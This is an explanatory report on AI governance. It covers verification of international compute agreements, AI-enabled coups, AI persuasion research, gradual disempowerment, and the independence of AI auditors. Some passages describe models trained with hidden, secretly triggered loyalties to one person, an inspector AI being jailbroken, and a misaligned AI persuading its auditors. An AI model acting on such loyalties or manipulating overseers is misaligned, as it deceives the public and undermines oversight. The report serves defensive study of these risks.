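Meters and logs are useful only in buildings the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden data centres is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training needs less compute. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A site small enough for satellites to miss could therefore host a training run that breaks the rules.

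Sales records help track some of the chips that could be used for undisclosed training. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what could be in place in about a year.

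Inspectors can visit a site at short notice and count the chips, but this only shows what was there that day. Whistleblowers can reveal what happened on other days and at sites inspectors don't know about. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who report unaccounted compute. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Small projects are harder to detect this way too, because fewer people can report them. If 50 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting the violation within a year, the chance that someone does is 64%. If only five know, it is 10%.

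### What rival states would need

Rival states cannot assume good faith from each other. A state that slows its AI development while its rival secretly continues may fall behind permanently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Each side would therefore want something like AAL-4, the highest assurance level.

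Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to examine how long a pause between two countries could last. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the model, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, the other country has less time to react and must monitor more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

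In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement. He chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact durations mean little. But his reasoning suggests that the cost of verification could determine how long an agreement lasts, as well as whether anyone signs it. One proposal he discusses, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, includes a five-year pause.

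Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that states could verify a crude agreement now, but not a precise one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. States could start using the last three now with little preparation, but a state that cheated could probably still get around the first three, which are technical. IFP reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It judged that none of the technologies was mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on them, which makes the forecast that AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 look optimistic.

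Governments that wanted an agreement today would have to rely on intelligence agencies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Confirming that a data centre has no power is much easier than confirming that its chips are doing only permitted work. IFP therefore warns that without better technology, an agreement to slow development could become an agreement to stop it. It recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China that began in September 2026 to discuss which verification methods each side would accept.

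### Leaks, abuse and the question of safety

Each state would also worry about what its rival's inspectors could learn. A device that checks every job on a network could also copy the weights. Gan cites earlier research arguing that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can make a country less secure, but he leaves this risk out of his own model. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data on small computer clusters that both sides have secured. IFP describes a trusted AI inspector that reads the secret material, reports only whether the inspected state has kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The inspected state might try to jailbreak the inspector.

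Verification could also give someone too much power, especially if the same equipment can switch off another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that evaders could learn from research on verification what to avoid.

Money is a smaller obstacle at this stage. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, much less than a large data centre. Equipping every data centre that an agreement covers would cost far more, and nobody has yet built a fully verifiable one.

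Even perfect verification would show only that both sides had kept the rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on training compute, or a maximum score on a test, may not address the risk it was meant to reduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states might ideally allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case. Its proposals focus on compute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to design such a system.

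Inspecting AI models is harder than inspecting nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, and everyone already knew what the missiles would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors who confirmed which model a data centre was running would still need the tests for misuse and misalignment to judge whether it was safe.

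## Disruption of institutions and the limits of company audits

An AI model could pass every test for misuse and misalignment and still help to weaken a government, a newspaper or a labour market. A small group could use AI to seize power, or AI could flood public debate with persuasive messages. Workers could lose their jobs faster than societies can adapt. People could come to depend on AI so gradually that they lose influence without noticing. An auditor working inside an AI developer might see much of the preparation for a coup, but would see almost nothing of this gradual dependence.

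### A coup with few human helpers

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run the ministries, and most of the population to keep working. Any of them can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems. Someone could also train a model to secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the public. If a chief executive had already replaced much of the staff with obedient AI, that AI could make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.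 Each model would then help to train its successor, and an army could eventually buy one of these models.

Forethought acknowledges that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Most of it also requires institutions to hand over important work to AI, so a country whose army still consists of people is much less exposed. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons, but thinks competition with rival states could rush them. A plotter might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

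In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI, with few people left to control it. This risk might make a careful plotter hesitate, but it would also endanger everyone else.

Protecting against coups can conflict with protecting against misuse. Forethought wants several independent bodies to have access to dangerous capabilities, so that nobody has sole access. But developers usually guard against misuse by restricting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Giving access to a small group of testers from different organisations is a reasonable compromise, although each additional user adds a risk of leaks.

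### Persuasion and trusted information

Elections and public debate depend partly on people's ability to weigh competing arguments. If AI argues better than people do, those who control the best models gain influence. The best measurement so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026. In its four preregistered experiments, people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations.

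In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

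| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused, relative to the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's lead over the debaters has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

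The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, but the slowed version wrote about 55 words after a delay of 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the people and models in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false. These results suggest that a persuader who makes things up loses little influence, which is a threat to trusted information.

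In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, while canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many votes for long, but some people talk to AI every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

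The participants were also paid to take part, whereas a voter can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than persuading them skilfully, and that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich rivals. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in text, but much weaker evidence that it will damage elections.

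### Rapid job loss

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could displace workers faster than earlier technologies did, and perhaps more permanently, because it substitutes for human thinking in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) responds to the usual objection that automation has always created new jobs as it removed old ones. It argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work as well.

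Historical evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could replace thinking so broadly. But the case for lasting job loss depends on a forecast of AI's capabilities, and Amodei himself calls such loss only "a decent possibility". He also expects AI to make new kinds of business possible.

Job loss can weaken institutions by reducing tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers for more than a century. A government that lost much of the tax on those wages would have to find the money elsewhere, just as more people needed its support.

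### Gradual dependence

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about AI's effect on people's influence than on their income. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. A government funded by income tax has reason to want educated and productive citizens, while one funded by oil can more easily ignore its citizens. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a democracy might come to resemble an oil state even if it still held elections.

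AI can disrupt institutions without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from automation can then spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on it. Every AI system involved could follow its instructions correctly, so a test for misalignment would find nothing wrong.

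Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two Boston University law professors, are more critical of the AI that institutions already use. Their paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, covers the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life. Its central claim, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), is that AI reduces transparency, cooperation and accountability. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think the damage mostly occurs when AI works as intended. For example, an official who follows a model's recommendation may save time but be unable to explain the decision to the person it affects.

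Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, admires the paper but writes in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its criticism applies to generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. The legal review site Jotwell describes public trust in institutions as falling year after year, and much of that decline came before chatbots.

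*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, societies would have more time to adapt.

People might also notice the problem and stop it, as governments have stopped other profitable practices, such as child labour. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments made those reforms while they still depended on their citizens' work. That reply is coherent, but it means their prediction of permanent loss rests on a situation that has never existed, in which governments do not need that work. The earlier stages, in which officials lose skills and companies hand over decisions, are easier to believe.

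### What audit frameworks cover

Brundage and colleagues compared the four categories of risk in their audit design with what company policies and laws already include.

| Risk category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
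| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not included | Partly |

Brundage and colleagues use "emergent social phenomena" to mean harms such as addiction to AI, psychosis and self-harm, not the decline of institutions. They count large-scale disinformation as misuse, so an audit could look for covert propaganda. But a lawful campaign that used AI to persuade millions of voters would probably fall outside all four categories.

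Brundage and colleagues leave out some structural risks as "not a design target", including the loss of analytical skills, the transformation of the economy, and society becoming less able to cope with power cuts because it relies on AI. They do not oppose auditing such risks, and they expect the scope of audits to change over time.

The list of four categories was tested against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered every entry that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list covers sudden failures, but poor evidence that it covers institutional disruption, because nobody would record a ministry's slow loss of expertise as an incident.

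Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is similarly narrow. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up those dangers. He would use other policies to deal with jobs and the abuse of power.

There is a reasonable case for leaving structural risks out of audits, because deciding whether a chatbot is good for democracy, for example, is a political judgement that companies could easily dispute. But readers of a clean audit report may not realise that the auditor didn't assess these risks.

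### What an auditor could still check

Developers hold some of the evidence about institutional disruption, and auditors can examine it there. Hidden loyalties are the clearest case. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internals, its training data, and the training code and its change history. The code and its history may be especially useful because current methods for finding a hidden objective in the model itself are unreliable.

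A model with a hidden loyalty might show it only when the user appears to be the person it serves. Auditors could test for this by repeating sensitive requests under the names of senior executives and officials, much as Transluce did when it tested how Claude responded to different users. The test would fail if a secret phrase triggered the behavior instead.

Forethought also suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing it in several places. If someone changed the weights later, their fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. This would not expose a loyalty inserted during training, so Forethought recommends that several people review the code and that different teams control different stages of the work. An auditor can check both practices from ordinary records.

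Auditors can also find out who uses a company's internal models and for what purpose. They could ask for a list of everyone who can run a model without safeguards, check whether any one person can grant that access alone, and compare the answers with the logs. Forethought wants these controls to apply to even the most senior executives. A review by the company's own staff would be weak protection, since they may work for the person they are reviewing.

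Reviewing the logs is difficult because a plotter's requests may look like normal work. Lobbying is legal, for example, and finding a security flaw is the first step in repairing it. Reviewers therefore need to know each user's job and look for patterns across many sessions. Even so, log review may be the most practical of the checks, because it needs no new science and auditors want much of the same evidence to judge the risk of theft or misuse.

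To check for manipulation, an auditor could test how persuasive a model is, whether it invents facts to win an argument, and whether it agrees to run fake accounts. If the company bans some political uses, the auditor could pose as a campaign to see whether the company enforces the ban. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a developer could also influence public debate by choosing which positions its models will argue for. An auditor could check for this by asking the model for the best case on both sides of a hundred issues and comparing the answers.

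It is less clear what would be a good safeguard against persuasion. Slowing the AI down worked in the experiment, but few customers would accept an assistant that takes a minute and a half to write 55 words. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors, so auditors should also be careful about discussing their findings with the model.

Developers also have data on how people use AI at work, which outsiders need to study AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has published an index of such data since early 2025. An auditor could check whether a company reports such figures honestly by drawing a separate sample. Suppose a company reported that users handed a whole task to the AI in 30% of business conversations, and the auditor found 40% in a random sample of 1,000. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, too small to account for the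 gap, so the company would need to explain it.

But even honestly reported figures would not show whether a worker who handed a task over to AI had moved on to better work or lost a job. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

### Harm that no single company causes

Suppose a ministry transfers 10% of its staff's remaining analysis to AI every year. After seven years, the staff do 48% of the analysis they did at the start. The ministry buys its models from three developers, and all three pass their audits because the models' answers are accurate and the contracts are lawful. No single year's change stands out, and none of the developers knows how much the ministry buys from the others.

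Even with complete information, auditors would not know how much institutional disruption to treat as unacceptable. It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but people broadly agree on what that threshold is meant to prevent. Nobody has established how much of its analysis a ministry can safely hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question.

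*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. Much of the work of managing it therefore has to happen where people use AI. A developer that refused to sell to a government ministry, for example, would achieve little if its competitors took the contract.

Examining the ministry would be more useful. Someone could switch off the AI for a week and see whether the staff could still produce a sound forecast, or give them a plausible but wrong forecast and see who noticed. Brundage and colleagues want separate assessments of AI in high-risk settings to complement audits of developers.

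Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide measurements, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content created by people, and the complexity of new laws. A statistics office could collect some of these figures now. They would at least show the direction of change, but without agreed thresholds governments could always put off a response.

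### Other ways to protect institutions

On jobs, Amodei wants governments to expand their economic statistics, because they have kinds of data that AI companies lack. He also suggests wage insurance. A worker who moved from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $45,000 would receive the $15,000 difference, which would make it easier to start again in a new field. Governments could also give tax incentives to employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a basic income, possibly funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains.

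These measures would help people who lose their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on them, because citizens who live on state payments have less power over the state than citizens who fund it. This objection applies less to wage insurance than to a basic income, because wage insurance keeps people in work.

Limits on governments address the danger of a coup more directly. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and have courts and legislatures oversee those used abroad, possibly through an off switch. He would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Forethought adds that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

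A leader who wanted to seize power could try to repeal such rules. Forethought accepts this, but argues that one person cannot remove them all, especially where a legislature oversees the government's AI or a supplier builds the limits into its product. An attempt to remove them would also warn other people.

Amodei argues that companies need checks too, and notes that the East India Company once took on some powers of a state. He is much less specific about these checks. Besides regulation, his main example is Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he encourages the industry to look for stronger arrangements. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in which powers the law limits.

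Competition policy could prevent any one developer from becoming indispensable. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, whose models could monitor one another. It also advises against merging frontier development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders would struggle to check such a project for hidden loyalties because they would lack comparable expertise. However, a single project might be easier to protect from theft, and its developers would have less reason to rush.

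More competition could also make gradual dependence worse, because it pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. Rules that bind every competitor would reduce this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when it cuts further into their profits, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind others.

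## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditors

For the risks that audits cover, the public depends on auditors being willing to report bad news. But a frontier developer usually chooses its own auditor, often pays for the audit, and need not invite the auditor back. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies selected. Government institutes also test models, so "entirely" is a little too strong, but they too have mostly needed the developers' consent.

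### What bad news costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects the work to continue for five years. If an unfavourable report makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the developer hires someone else, the report costs the auditor about $1.25 million in expected fees. Hiding the bad news is also risky. Let *d* be the probability that someone later discovers the omission, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. Honesty pays only if

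*d* × *L* > $1.25 million.

If *d* is 5%, *L* must exceed $25 million, which is more than many small evaluators could pay. Scholl mentions a fine of $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange. A fine of that size would be too small in this example even if discovery were certain.

Few auditors make such a calculation, and many would report honestly at a loss. But the bias can also be unconscious.

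Auditors who refuse payment from developers still depend on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two bills on AI auditors, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An organisation that mainly tests unreleased models has much more to lose if developers withdraw access than one that has other work. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter speaking for Redwood Research writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

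Credit ratings provide some evidence that the fear of losing business changes conclusions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, however, so the paper's own randomised trial is better evidence.

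### A trial with 473 factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system for two years.

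| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, and often below the cost of taking the readings | A flat rate that covered the readings and a modest profit |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance of an unannounced back-check |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy in the second year |

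In a *back-check*, an independent technical agency measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a random sample of plants under the usual system, which let them compare auditors' reports with the probable pollution levels in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often putting it only just below. Auditors in the trial system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, which would leave a rate of about 6%. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

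Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems, they found that the auditors told the truth more often when the plant did not choose and pay them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Gujarat already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, auditors could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Proper measurements cost more than that, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

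Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most, though they have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. A policymaker who copied only the central pool for AI audits could not count on the same result.

### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that certifying and rotating auditors can fail if the company still chooses and pays them. There is no obvious reason AI auditors would be immune to the pressure this creates. However, Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors, and AI differs from factory pollution in several important ways.

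A second agency with the right instrument could repeat a pollution reading, and an overseer could repeat some of an AI auditor's work, such as a set of questions about pathogens or an attack on a filter. But nobody can measure whether a model is severely misaligned, so the overseer can't check an auditor's opinion on that by repeating a measurement. The overseer could instead secretly plant flaws, as in the blind auditing exercises, and see whether the auditor finds them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires an inspector makes random changes to test the inspector's reports.

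Back-checks also deter cheating better when each auditor has many clients. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check was 96%. At the same rate, an AI auditor that falsified reports on three developers would have only a 49% chance of being back-checked at least once. To raise this to 90%, the overseer would have to give each report about a 54% chance of a back-check.

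The factories also had to take part. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer that disliked a randomly assigned auditor could often refuse. The factories reduced their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, so more honest AI audits would achieve less if developers faced no consequences for bad results.

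### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and in 2000 earned slightly more from the consulting than from the audit. An auditor that also sells consulting to a client can lose far more than the audit fee by upsetting that client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. The rule would matter most for large professional firms, which have more to sell to a developer than a small nonprofit does.

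Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in bank accounts turned out not to exist. For years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. An auditor checking how much computing power an AI developer used should, where possible, get the figures from the cloud provider or from a meter the developer does not control.

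Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and important officials did not know how powerful the flight-control software involved in the crashes had become. A government that licenses private AI auditors would need enough experts of its own to notice when the auditors miss something.

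### When a clean report makes people less careful

Part of the expectations gap in accounting comes from readers who want a guarantee that no auditor could give, such as that the company is honest and financially healthy. Clearer language in the audit report can correct that misunderstanding. But sometimes readers reasonably expect a check that the auditor did not do, such as directly confirming that the money exists, and only a better audit can fix that.

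For AI, the gap could be wider because people are less familiar with what the tests can show. In a sales presentation, "We found no evidence of help with biological weapons in three weeks of testing" could easily become "independently audited as safe". Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. This would take little effort and would make such rewording harder to get away with, at least in official documents.

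A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if people relax their own checks. Suppose a hospital's trial of a new AI system would catch 30% of dangerous faults, and an outside audit would independently catch 20%. If the hospital still runs its trial after a clean audit, the two catch 44% between them. If it skips the trial because the system passed the audit, only 20% of the faults are caught, and patients are worse off than with no audit.

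The hospital example supports part of Scholl's charge that audits can lend false credibility. The danger grows if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as in the scheme Scholl criticises, because injured people then lose a remedy. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But the hospital example also shows that even a weak audit helps people who treat it as one piece of evidence and keep their own checks.

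The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the Center's post, told Jefferson Public Radio that when organisations commission an assessment only to comply with a law, they are more likely to do the minimum, and assessors can find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

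A legal requirement would still reach developers that would otherwise have no audit. It could let auditors widen their investigation when they find something suspicious, which would make minimal compliance harder. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also want audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies. An auditor could, for instance, ask whether managers lose a bonus if they delay a release.

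### Who should pay, and who should choose

Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of audit funding besides the audited developer, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence about which would work best, but call for progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic has said it eventually wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

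A small levy on developers' revenue could pay for many audits. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. That could fund up to 100 AAL-2 audits, which cost $1 million or more each.

A pooled fund does not make auditors independent if developers can still choose among them, because lenient auditors would attract more work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, which could also assign the auditors. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby it, especially if their contributions gave them seats on its board. Purely random assignment could send a biology specialist to inspect chip records, so it would be better to draw at random from the auditors qualified for the job and let the developer object only for stated security reasons.

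Until such a body exists, it could help to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor paid equally by each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be enough leading AI developers for several auditors to do this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

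More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. Using several groups would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by dropping the group that found it. It would also cost more and increase the number of people who could leak secrets.

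A *cooling-off period* is a required wait between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. It reduces the temptation to go easy on a former colleague or a future employer. But many of the people who best understand how frontier models are trained have recently worked at a frontier company, and some still own shares that they can't sell quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit, but would bar anyone who directly owns shares in the developer from leading the audit. This is a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, provided the audit report discloses the conflicts of interest.

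### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so customers have little besides reputation to judge them by. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so academics and students could take part.

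An exam can show that auditors know how to do the work, as Gujarat's certified auditors presumably did, but someone also has to check the work they do. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the auditors of listed companies. Congress created the board, which decides who may audit these companies, investigates failures and sets fines, after Enron and other accounting scandals. But Congress did not change who pays for audits or require companies to rotate auditors, though three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator had supported mandatory rotation.

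Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and enough money to pay more than government salaries. It could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments could appoint its board to reduce the risk of capture, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

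An oversight body would need time, legislation and some of the same experts that auditors are trying to hire. It could also push auditors towards whatever is easiest to inspect, such as complete paperwork. It may also hesitate to punish a large auditor. After Enron, Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned the firm, but Scholl writes that governments have since avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few would remain. In AI, barring a single leading evaluator could remove much of the available expertise.

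Evaluators could start checking each other's work before any such body exists. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants them to share their results so that others can judge its quality. Sharing results would be much cheaper than a second audit, but confidentiality terms would often be an obstacle.

### Protecting honest testers and punishing careless ones

Outsiders sometimes have to break a developer's terms of use to test its safeguards. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a company bans suspicious accounts has to behave suspiciously. The company could then close the researcher's account or even sue. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal *safe harbours* to protect such work. Software security researchers already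 had more protection of this kind.

Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow good practice, report problems responsibly and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. Without these conditions, a criminal could seek protection by claiming to have been testing. Developers can act before there is a law by promising not to retaliate and publishing rules for permitted tests, though a company can withdraw a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

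Employees who talk to auditors may need protection too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Auditors who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are unsure what they may tell them.

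Liability does the opposite of a safe harbour by making auditors pay for careless work. In the earlier calculation, it raises *L*, the loss an auditor faces if someone discovers a hidden finding. But an auditor that owns $5 million can lose only about $5 million, however large the damages. Beyond that point, raising the penalty doesn't make cheating any less attractive, and only a higher chance of discovery does. With *L* at $5 million, the chance of discovery, *d*, would have to be above 25% for honesty to be more profitable, which is another reason for back-checks.

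Heavy liability could also drive away good auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that small auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outsiders are most needed. They also warn of a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A reasonable rule would hold auditors liable for negligence or concealment, but not for a carefully reasoned conclusion that later proves wrong.

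### Insurers

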